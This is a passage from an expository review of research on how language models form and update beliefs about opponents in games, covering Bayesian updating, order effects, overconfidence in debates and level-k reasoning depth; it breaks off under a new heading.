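Sobotka and colleagues applied the coefficient to the stated and internal beliefs of their three open models. The repeated matrix games are the cleanest test because the prompt gave the probability that each opponent type would play A, as in the example above. A reader can therefore work out the correct update from the prompt without guessing how the opponent thinks.

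In the early rounds of these games, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for internal beliefs was close to 1, so the updates were also about the right size. Both kinds of belief then followed the rule less closely. By round 10, the coefficient for internal beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. The slope also gradually fell below 1, which means that Llama's internal beliefs responded less and less to new evidence.

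Closed models showed the same decline in their stated beliefs, but it was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering. The decline also appeared when the open models played the game framed as a business decision. The histories were only a few lines long, so prompt length is unlikely to be the cause.

The slope may fall because the models track the opponent's average behavior but not how many rounds that average is based on. Suppose the opponent has played A in three of four rounds. In the example with two types, the odds of type 1 are then 8:3, or 73%. If the opponent has played A in 15 of 20 rounds, the average is the same but the odds are about 135:1, or more than 99%. Another A raises the average from 0.75 to 0.80 after four rounds but only to 0.76 after 20, while the correct change in log-odds is 0.69 in both cases. A belief that depends only on the average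 will therefore move less and less as the game goes on. Sobotka and colleagues did not test this explanation. The slope of an internal belief also depends on how training scaled the probe's output, so the fall in the correlation is the more reliable result.

In Generalized Kuhn Poker and The Chameleon, the coefficient for internal beliefs had already fallen below half its initial value by the third turn. The correct update is less certain in these games, because the researchers calculated it from probabilities that the player being measured never saw. They got these by asking the opposing model how likely it would be to make each bet with each possible card, or how likely a speaker would be to give a clue if a particular player were the chameleon. A player might reasonably expect an opponent to bet high with a strong card, but would score poorly if the opponent also bets high with weak ones.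 The fast decline could therefore reflect bad updating, a wrong idea of how the opponent plays, or both.

### Which rounds leave a trace

Bayes' rule weights every round equally when the opponent's strategy is fixed, so an A in round 7 counts as much as an A in round 1. Sobotka and colleagues tested how well Llama's activations in round 15 preserved the opponent's past moves by training probes to recover each one.

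The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, with probes becoming almost perfect after only about 20 passes through the training data. Probes for the middle rounds took longer. The opponent's first move also explained more of the variation in Llama's activations than the opponent's type did. People similarly remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. The experiment does not establish this, because it measured how quickly a probe learned to read each move, not how much the move influenced Llama's belief or choice. The probe could also recover the middle moves with more training. A more direct test would shuffle the history and ask for the belief again, since a Bayesian facing these opponents would give the same answer.

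### Inferences with several steps

The size of an update depends on the likelihood ratio, which a player may first have to work out. In the opponent-type test by Sobotka and colleagues, working it out takes one step when the prompt gives each type's strategy, two when the strategies differ between blue and red rounds, and three when the prompt gives only payoffs.

The accuracy of the larger open models fell sharply between one step and two. With three steps it stayed at that level or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. Yet probes could recover the opponent's strategy and a game's equilibrium separately, so the models seem to have difficulty combining them. A more flexible probe, with two hidden layers, declined in the same way as the linear one, so the activations probably did not encode the answer in a nonlinear form that the linear probe missed.

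Some of the later difficulty may come from the games. In the study's sample prompt for one step, the two types play A with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63. The sample payoff tables for three steps lead to equilibrium probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.70, which are closer together. After eight rounds, a perfect Bayesian would name the right type about 85% of the time with the first pair and 72% with the second. A model's accuracy could therefore fall by about 13 percentage points between the two games even if it reasoned perfectly.

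This cannot explain the drop from one step to two, because the open models had more useful evidence in the two-step version but used it less well.

### Separating old evidence from new

A slope below 1 shows that a player's beliefs move too little in response to new evidence, but it doesn't show how the player treats earlier evidence. The economist David Grether proposed a model in 1980 that gives each its own weight:

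log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β × log of the likelihood ratio

Here α is the weight on the prior, meaning the belief held before the new observation, and β is the weight on the evidence. Both are 1 for a Bayesian. A player with β below 1 under-reacts to evidence, and one with β above 1 over-reacts. A player with α below 1 shows base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what was already known. (Some papers, such as *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), use the two letters the other way round.)

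The difference is easy to see in the example with two types:

| Seen so far | Bayes' rule | Half weight on evidence | Half weight on prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| A, A | 80% | 67% | 74% |
| A, A, B | 57% | 54% | 36% |

The player who under-reacts is too cautious but still favors type 1 at the end. The player who neglects the prior switches to type 2, because the latest observation counts in full while earlier ones count for less. The earlier ones lose weight because the prior in each round of a repeated game is the conclusion from the round before, so base-rate neglect discounts them again every round.

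Base-rate neglect also makes the order of the evidence matter, because later evidence gets more weight. With the order B, A, A, the same player ends at 68% instead of 36%. A player with α above 1 gives too much weight to the earliest evidence. If α is 1, order makes no difference, even for a player who badly under-reacts. Researchers can therefore test α by changing the order, even if they don't know the likelihoods.

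Researchers can take logarithms and estimate the weights on the prior and the evidence with a linear regression. In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), people gave the prior an average weight of 0.68 and the evidence 2.20, so they underweighted the prior and over-reacted to the evidence. A regression with a single slope would not have separated these two errors.

The regression can't estimate α if everyone starts with even odds and sees all the evidence at once, because the prior log-odds are then zero and α has no effect. If the reported prior contains random error, the estimate of α will be too low, and the player will appear to neglect the prior when the researcher has only measured it badly. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* addresses this second problem by using the true prior, which the experimenters know, to correct for errors in the reported one.

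Sobotka and colleagues fitted one slope and did not estimate the two weights. The models' later updates may have been too small because the models gave too little weight to new evidence, but forgetting could also have contributed. As a game goes on, evidence usually builds up in favor of the true type. A player who forgets some of it in every round slips back towards even odds, which partly cancels the next update towards the true type.

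### Large updates that ignore the evidence

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found a very different pattern in the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, in two-player poker. They collected 1,084 of the model's stated beliefs about its opponent's hand and compared each with two benchmarks. The card-only posterior uses the cards the model can see but ignores the betting. The strategy-aware posterior also updates on the opponent's actions.

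Llama's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior than to the one that also uses the betting, as if the betting had barely changed them. The two distances differed by only 0.014 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, but the large sample makes the difference statistically clear.

Llama's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Llama changed its beliefs by roughly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak. If the spread of the updates was inflated to the same degree, the formula gives a slope of about 0.2 to 0.4. A researcher who reported only the slope would conclude that Llama updated too little, when its updates were too large and almost unrelated to the evidence.

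Llama also put the probability that its opponent held a "trash" hand at 17%, compared with 66% in the benchmark. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect, since most poker hands are weak. But in Grether's model, base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to a prior that the player already has. Llama may instead have started with the wrong prior, perhaps because written accounts of poker focus on memorable hands. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask Llama for its belief before any betting.

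The strategy-aware benchmark needs an assumption about how the opponent plays, and this assumption can make a sensible belief look wrong. For example, *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for their beliefs in five small games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. It then calculated what a Bayesian would believe if the opponent were playing an equilibrium strategy.

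The models' beliefs differed from this benchmark by 0.25 to 0.29 in total variation distance. This was only modestly better than a uniform distribution over all the possibilities. The models closed 16% to 29% of the gap between that distribution and the benchmark. They sometimes gave probability to hidden states that the benchmark ruled out.

Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is exact against only one of the four opponents the models faced, the equilibrium player. Another opponent always bet, so its bets carried no information about its cards, and a model that had worked out the rule should ignore them. But the equilibrium benchmark counts the bets as evidence and would penalize the model for ignoring them. The average distance from the benchmark therefore combines errors in updating with legitimate disagreement about how the opponent plays. Still, models this small,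 answering without any memory of earlier play, probably made many real errors.

### Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule

Changing the order of the evidence avoids the need for a likelihood. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a game based on criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A prosecutor, who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, reveals evidence in three stages. After each stage, a model playing the court decides whether to convict, with the goal of reaching the correct verdict.

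The researchers fixed the order of the evidence in advance. In the prosecution condition, the items that most favored conviction came first, and in the defense condition they came last. By the third stage, the courts in both conditions had seen all the evidence. A Bayesian court would then hold the same belief in either condition, even if some items overlapped, unless it treated the order itself as evidence.

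All six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, were more likely to convict when the evidence came in the prosecution's order. Telling the models to update by Bayes' rule did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a primacy bias, in which the court gives early evidence too much weight and discounts later evidence that contradicts it. In Grether's terms, this looks like a weight above 1 on the prior, which is the reverse of base-rate neglect.

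They also describe a sharp fall in convictions as weaker evidence followed strong evidence. A Bayesian should become less sure of guilt when later items favor the defendant, so the fall is not a mistake in itself. In the first round, GPT-5, told to follow Bayes' rule, convicted 87% of the time in the prosecution condition and 22% in the defense condition. Such first-round gaps are not mistakes in themselves either, because the two courts had seen different evidence at that point. Only a gap that remains at the end counts against Bayesian updating.

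The main measure in this experiment was the verdict, which depends on how sure the court must be before it convicts. Verdicts can therefore hide departures from Bayes' rule. For example, another instruction in the study was to use Grether's model with α = 1 and β = 2, which doubles the weight on the evidence. From an even prior, doubling the log-odds makes a belief more extreme but never moves it across 50%. A court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence should therefore reach the same verdicts as a Bayesian.

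With the Bayesian instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1's first-round conviction rate rose from 56% to 88% in the prosecution condition and from 12% to 41% in the defense condition. Without the instruction, the model may have required a probability of guilt well above 50% before convicting, as a real court would. Or it may have taken the instruction as general encouragement to convict. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

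The researchers also asked the models directly for their beliefs and compared the answers with approximate Bayesian ones, in trials where the items of evidence were roughly independent. The larger models' answers correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and the smaller models' correlated more weakly. The Bayesian answers rely on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the strength of each item, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. A moderate correlation is consistent with the models usually changing their beliefs in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether they change them enough.

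### When both sides expect to win

Bayes' rule has another consequence that researchers can test without a likelihood: a player cannot expect in advance to become more confident. In the example with two types, the player begins at 50% and expects the opponent to play A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. An A would raise the belief in type 1 to 2/3, and a B would lower it to 1/4. The average of the two is

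0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5,

which is where the player started. If confidence goes up on average over many games, something other than Bayesian updating must be raising it, unless the players began with too little confidence.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debater made three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two sides' probabilities should add up to 100% on average.

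The debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 73% after the first speech, before they had seen anything from the other side. It rose to 78% after the second and 83% after the third. The two sides' estimates added up to about 146% at the start and 167% at the end. If each side had bought a ticket worth $1 for a win, at a price equal to its final estimate, the seller would have collected about $1.67 per debate and paid out $1.

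In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates of their own chance of winning were at least 75%. This can be reasonable in any single debate, because each debater gave its estimate after reading its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two players with different information can both have good reason to be confident, like two poker players who each hold a strong hand. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call the result mathematically impossible for a contest with one winner. But the averages are too high, because justified estimates above 50% should be balanced by others below 50%.

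The missing speech may help explain the rise in confidence. A debater who has just written a good rebuttal should expect the other side to have written one too, and will gain confidence with every speech if they forget this.

Models could also start with high confidence because they expect a weaker opponent, so the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Average confidence in winning then began at 64% and rose to 75%. When the prompt also said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average began at 50% and ended at 57%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. Opening confidence still varied between models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%.

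College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident. Their estimates averaged 65%, but varied far more than the models' did. The prompt asked models to think of their answers as bets in dollars, which may not be quite the same as asking for a probability, but this would not easily explain why the bets went up.

### Which deviations recur?

The sensitivity to order and the debaters' rising confidence depend least on a researcher's assumptions, because neither test requires a model of how the opponent plays. The decline over rounds in the matrix games depends on them nearly as little, because the prompt supplied the likelihoods. It also appeared in every model tested, open or closed. The poker results and the distances from equilibrium beliefs depend more on the benchmark.

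Across these results, models' beliefs respond to things that should not matter, such as the round number, the position of a piece of evidence or which side the model is on. The size and direction of the error are less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size early in the matrix games but several times too large in poker. The matrix-game result is for internal beliefs about two types whose strategies were in the prompt, while the poker result is for stated beliefs about a whole range of hands, with no strategies given. The same model can therefore under-react or over-react, depending on the task and on how researchers measure the belief.

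In *Steering the Herd* (2025), models decided one after another whether to buy a product, each with a private signal and some knowledge of what the group believed. When the group had become pessimistic, the models over-reacted to occasional good news. As a result, the group's belief shifted more slowly than a Bayesian group's would have.

Models do not always cling to their first beliefs, though the primacy effect in the trials might suggest that they do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested for this in simulated experiments, outside any game. A Bayesian's current belief should not predict its next update, so a model is becoming entrenched if its high beliefs tend to rise further and its low ones to fall further. The models tested showed no such entrenchment.

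Reasoning before answering affects updating more clearly than any other difference between models. It slowed the decline over rounds and helped with two-step inferences. In the debates, however, Prasad and Nguyen found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size, its benchmark scores or whether it was built for reasoning. Reasoning helps when the prompt contains the probabilities a player needs, but it may help less when the player has to judge the strength of its own argument without being given a likelihood.

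## How much reasoning do language models attribute to an opponent in a one-shot game?

A player in a one-shot game has no past moves to learn from, so any belief about the opponent has to come from the rules, the payoffs and whatever the player knows about who the opponent is. One way to form such a belief is to work out what the opponent would do, knowing that the opponent may be trying to predict the player too. Economists count the steps in this kind of reasoning, and several research groups have tried to count them in language models.

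### Counting the steps

In the beauty contest, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed multiple of the average, usually two thirds. (The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a contest in which people guess which faces others will find prettiest.) Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who does not reason strategically and here picks a number at random. Level-0 choices therefore average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and chooses two thirds of it, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on:

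50 → 33.3 → 22.2 → 14.8 → …

The numbers approach 0, the Nash equilibrium. People rarely choose a number that low. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, the average choice was about 36.7.

A level-k player assumes that everyone else is one level lower. In cognitive hierarchy theory, the player instead expects a mix of all lower levels, with Poisson weights proportional to τʲ/j! for level j, where τ is the mean of the full distribution. For example, in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess and level-0 players average 50, a level-2 player with τ = 1.5 expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. Researchers often fit τ to a set of choices and report it as the average depth of reasoning.

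In the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A player who ignores the opponent will ask for 20, which is the level-0 choice. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. The best response to 11 is 20, so the choices repeat after level 9.

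Players do best when they reason one step further than their opponents, so a deeper choice is not always better. Against an opponent who requests 20, a request of 19 earns 39, but a request of 18 earns only 18. In Nagel's experiment, two thirds of the average was about 24.5. A level-2 choice of 22.2 would have come close, but a level-3 choice of 14.8 would have been further away than the level-1 choice, and the equilibrium choice of 0 would have been further still.

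A choice alone therefore cannot show how deeply a player can reason. A model that chooses 33.3 may be incapable of a second step, or it may be capable of ten and expect its opponents to choose at random. In some games, different levels also lead to the same choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, describe a bargaining game in which the best response to any claim is to claim everything that is left. A level-1 player claims what level 0 leaves, and a level-2 player claims what level 1 leaves, which is the same amount that level 0 claimed.

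### Telling a model how deeply its opponent reasons

Researchers can separate a model's reasoning ability from its beliefs about the opponent by stating the opponent's level of reasoning in the prompt. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) did this with eight models, from OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 down to Mistral Small, which has about 24 billion parameters. The models played three games, including the money request game and a beauty contest with 11 players and a multiplier of 0.9. Players in the beauty contest chose numbers from 1,250 to 8,761, which ruled out the familiar answers of 33 and 22.

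Both of these games appear in many published texts, so a model might remember the answers. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli therefore invented a third, the unlabeled matrix game, which has no story. Each player chooses one of six letters, and a table of arbitrary-looking numbers gives the payoffs, which are always the same for both players. At level 1, the row player assumes the opponent chooses at random, and the best choice is C. The best choices at levels 2 to 6 are B, D, E, F and A, so each of the first six levels has its own action. From level 7 onwards the best choice alternates between F and A, so a model only needs to know whether the level is odd or even.

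Most models could best respond at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Success in the matrix game is good evidence that the models were not just recalling answers. But the prompt defined the levels and told the models to work up through them, so the result doesn't show that they would reason this way unprompted. A model could also have chosen A without considering the opponent, because that row contains the largest payoff in the table. When the prompt described the opponent as an expert, the models' choices did lean towards the action with the highest payoff.

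The models made the most errors in the beauty contest. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute these errors to arithmetic, since scores often improved when they accepted answers within 10% of the right one instead of 5%. But with a multiplier of 0.9, a model that reasons one level too deep gives an answer exactly 10% too low, so this mistake is also marked correct under the looser standard.

Zhang and Sarkar found that four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, erred mainly by taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, while their best responses were correct. They designed games in which each level of reasoning has its own action. In one game, successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot just keep subtracting the same number. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the models stayed accurate up to a depth of ten. Accuracy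 fell sharply when the models had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves.

### What models expect of people and of machines

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then let the models choose how many levels to reason. They ran the 0.9 beauty contest 100 times with each model and described the other players as human. Six of the eight models most often chose level 3 or 4, although many of them could reason to much higher levels. In 37% of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking worked out more steps than it used. In one run it calculated the level-4 answer, 3,285, but chose 3,650, explaining that most players would stop between levels 1 and 3.

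This looks like a low estimate of the opponents' reasoning rather than a limit on the model's own. But a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its choice. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote out about three steps of reasoning per run, yet the number it chose most often matched level 9.

Changing the description of the opponents gives better evidence. The researchers tested this in the standard game, with numbers from 0 to 100 and a multiplier of two thirds. The table gives each model's most common level, where "0" means the model went directly to the equilibrium choice.

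| Model | Against humans | Against language models | Against experts | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | Level 2 | Level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
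| Mistral Small 3.2 | Level 2 | 0 | Level 5 | 0 |

Every model chose a higher number against humans than against copies of itself, so those that made a level-2 choice against humans could go beyond level 2. Some models reasoned that language models learn from human writing and would therefore play one level above people. However, a model can jump to 0 without a long chain of reasoning by remembering that 0 is the equilibrium.

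In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) also found that models adjust to their opponents. They gave five models 16 beauty contests from earlier experiments on people and collected 50 answers from each model per contest. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 8.5 on average when told that its opponents had scored highly on a test of cognitive reflection, and 27.9 when told that they had scored low. The other four models also chose lower numbers against high-scoring opponents.

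But the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so the model may have been imitating a weaker reasoner, regardless of how it expected its opponents to reason. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's prompt has a milder form of this problem, since it counted the model as one of the humans or experts.

The models usually chose lower numbers than people did. In the version with undergraduates and a multiplier of two thirds, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, compared with 36.7 for Nagel's students. Against those students, GPT-4o's average of 22.0 would have been close to the winning number, and Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8 would have been the furthest away.

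### A dominant strategy that models missed

A player in a two-player beauty contest can choose optimally without any belief about the opponent. If the players choose a and b, two thirds of their average is (a + b)/3, which is always closer to the smaller number. The lower choice wins, so 0 is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other choice whatever the opponent does.

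Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' explanations in 500 answers for this argument, and it found the argument in none of them. Llama 4 Maverick chose only 0.9 on average against a conference audience, but it never gave the right reason for choosing so low. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 21.7 on average against one student and 20.6 against 17 students, as if the two games were the same. People often miss the argument too. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0.

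These models seem to have applied the usual level-k steps without checking whether they suited the game. In a different experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview almost always made the equilibrium choice in the two-player game, so the failure may not extend to models that reason at length. But that experiment measured only the choice, and o1-preview may have chosen 0 without working out why it was safe.

### When reasoning goes round in a circle

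The money request game has no final level of reasoning. No single pair of requests is an equilibrium, but the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomize. A request of 20 always earns 20. A request of 19 earns the same on average only if the opponent asks for 20 with probability 5%, because 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. By the same reasoning, the opponent must ask for 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%, which leaves 25% for 15. A request of 14 would then earn only 19 on average, so neither player makes it.

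In this game, several of Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's models stopped working through levels and looked for the equilibrium. They often chose a number between 15 and 20, especially against experts, but instead of randomizing they chose the same one or two numbers nearly every time, and raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference. o3-mini, for example, noted that all six requests earn 20 on average and chose the lowest, 15. Requesting 15 is a best response to an opponent who randomizes correctly, but an opponent who expects it can request 14 and earn 34.

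Models that mentioned Nash equilibrium in their reasoning did not always make a choice consistent with it. When its reasoning mentioned Nash, DeepSeek R1 chose a number from 15 to 20 in 332 of 345 runs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking did so in only 28 of 177.

Other models chose a prominent number, such as the lowest or highest available, without working through the opponent's reasoning. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli call these rules new heuristics that models invent for the task. Each model used its own rules consistently, but choosing the end of a range is not a new idea. These rules make it risky to infer a belief from a choice. For example, a request of 11 looks like level-9 reasoning, but the model may have just picked the smallest number.

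### Do reasoning models think further ahead?

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three trained to reason before answering. They asked each model for 100 independent answers and estimated τ from the results. They used the beauty contest, the money request game, and a guessing game in which two players each have their own multiplier and range of numbers.

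| | Beauty contest, 2/3 | Beauty contest, 4/3 | Guessing game | Money request game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
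| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models generally reasoned more deeply, most clearly in the guessing game. In the beauty contest, all three standard models could best respond when tested with the other players' numbers known, so their shallow choices were not due to not knowing how. In the guessing game, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash almost always failed the same test, and Kader and Lee dropped them.

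Estimated depth of reasoning collapsed in every model when the beauty contest used a multiplier of 4/3, although this should make the game easier. The choices go from 50 to 66.7 and 88.9, and the next step reaches the upper limit of 100, which is the equilibrium. Kader and Lee suspect that the models learned mostly from examples in which the numbers go down. The money request game also reversed the usual ranking, with people reasoning much more deeply than the models. Most people asked for 17 or 18, while o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 often asked for 20 or chose apparently at random.

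The estimates for people show that τ can be unreliable. In the standard beauty contest the estimate was 0, which would mean that nobody reasoned at all, yet the same people's average guess was well below 50. In a version that did not specify the number of players, the estimate was 3.01. Differences of one or two steps between models may therefore not be meaningful.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models in 13 matrix games and found that their depth of reasoning varied greatly between games. It estimated o1's average depth at 4.74 in a competitive game and 0.14 in a game that mixed cooperation with conflict. DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.72 in the mixed one. Longer reasoning did not reliably lead to better choices.

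The models' written reasoning suggests why. In nearly every case, o1 looked for the action with the best worst-case result, while R1 assumed the opponent would pursue its own payoff. The worst-case rule works well in competitive games but requires no belief about what the opponent will do. The estimate of 4.74 for o1 therefore doesn't mean it worked through nearly five levels of the opponent's reasoning.

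The estimates are even harder to interpret in a prisoner's dilemma, Jia and colleagues' example of a mixed game. Defection is the dominant strategy, so every player from level 1 upwards should defect. A low estimate could come from shallow reasoning or from a preference for cooperating, which Healy found in some people.

### Small models that keep to one level

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found much less flexible play. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 conditions that also varied the temperature, the numerical precision, the wording of the prompt and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. In a one-shot beauty contest, each size of model mostly guessed one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels. Raising the temperature spread the models' guesses more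 widely around the same level but did not produce guesses at other levels. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed level that its training has linked to the type of game.

Teo also reports that larger models reason more deeply, but the evidence from the beauty contest is weak. At most temperatures, four of the six sizes fell in the expected order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The other two did not fit the order. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.9 when its parameters were stored with four bits each and 44.5 with eight, so its apparent depth depended on how it was compressed. Alekseenko and colleagues give better evidence from another family of models, Llama, whose average choice in the standard game fell from 53.0 with 1 billion parameters to 17.7 with 405 billion.

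Teo's largest model chose 44.4 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning from 50, but two steps from 100, since 100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.4. The model may therefore have started from 100 and reasoned two steps. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so no rational player needs to choose a higher number, and a player who expects everyone to realize this has no reason to go above 44.4.

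Teo's claim that the models do not update within a game comes from a different task, a public goods game with ten rounds. Four players decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. But the players in each group were copies of one model, and if they all contributed similar amounts, they had little reason to change their expectations of each other. When Teo told the largest model what the others contributed on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do.

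The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. A model can adjust its depth of reasoning to a description of its opponent, as Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found, and still fail to learn from that opponent's moves over several rounds. Teo did not vary who the opponents were, so the fixed reasoning levels in the beauty contest don't show that the models would ignore such a description.

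Differences between games also explain some of the conflict. Even o1-preview's estimated depth fell from 4.42 to 0.95 when only the multiplier changed. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), both people and models played the equilibrium less often when it took more steps to find. A model's measured level in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict its level in another.

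Model size cannot explain the rest of the disagreement. Qwen 3 32B has about as many parameters as Teo's largest model, but it chose level 3 against humans and level 0 against other language models. Qwen 3 had been trained to reason before answering, and Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's prompt explained the levels, while Teo's prompt followed the instructions given to human players. Testing both models with both prompts would show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the explanation.

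## Can language models infer the strategy of an opponent who adapts to them?

In a repeated game, the player and the opponent may be learning about each other at the same time. In the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, the opponent's strategy was fixed, so this complication did not arise. When the opponent adapts, old evidence about its strategy goes out of date, and the player's moves affect what the opponent does next.

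Doing well against an opponent who adapts can mean earning a good payoff, accurately forecasting the opponent's next action, or tracking what the opponent believes. Payoff is the easiest to measure, but a good payoff doesn't show that the model can do either of the other two.

### Winning without a belief

Suppose a model is the seeker in a hide-and-seek game with two actions, and the hider plays win-stay, lose-shift, repeating its action after a win and changing it after a loss. In the first round both choose action 1, so the hider loses and moves to action 2. If the seeker also moves to action 2, the hider loses again and goes back to action 1. A seeker that keeps alternating between the two actions will therefore win every round without forecasting the hider's moves.

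In *Beyond Successful Play*, the open model Qwen2.5-72B played hide-and-seek matches of 50 rounds. In one of its two roles, it won 49 rounds in all 20 matches against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, it won only 37% of rounds as seeker and 34% as hider, which is worse than it would have done by tossing a coin.

A good payoff doesn't require an accurate forecast either. If the hider chooses action 1 with probability 0.55, a seeker who forecasts 0.95 will choose action 1 and earn 0.1 per round on average, the most any seeker can earn against this hider. A seeker who forecasts 0.5 and picks at random earns nothing on average. Yet the first forecast has a squared error of 0.16, and the second only 0.0025.

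A player can forecast an opponent's moves well without knowing what the opponent believes. An opponent who chooses action 1 in 70% of rounds may do so out of habit, or because of what it expects the player to do. Counting its past moves gives a forecast of 0.7 in both cases. The difference shows only when the player changes its own behavior, because an opponent who acts on expectations will then change too.

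### Opponents that model the player

To test whether a model tracks beliefs, researchers need an opponent whose beliefs they know. *Beyond Successful Play* uses programs as opponents, each with a different order of reasoning. An order-0 opponent learns how often the player tends to choose each action and responds to that. An order-1 opponent assumes the player is an order-0 learner who draws conclusions from the opponent's moves. An order-2 opponent assumes the player may be order-0 or order-1 and learns which.

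Suppose the model is now the hider. Over the last ten rounds, it has chosen action 1 seven times, and the seeker has chosen action 1 eight times. An order-0 seeker expects the hider to choose action 1 again, so it chooses action 1. An order-1 seeker expects the hider to avoid action 1 after seeing the seeker choose it eight times, so it chooses action 2. The hider should therefore choose action 2 against the order-0 seeker and action 1 against the order-1 seeker, although the history is the same.

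In each round, the researchers can see the opponent's belief about the player and the probability of each action the opponent might take. They can compare a model's forecast of the opponent's action with the true probability, and its second-order belief with the opponent's actual belief.

The opponent's current belief is only part of what it keeps in memory. An order-0 opponent needs two numbers, but an order-1 opponent needs 13 and an order-2 opponent 37, including estimates of how the player learns. Two opponents with the same current belief can therefore react differently to the next move. To track an order-2 opponent over many rounds, a model must infer much more than one probability.

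### Payoffs in two games

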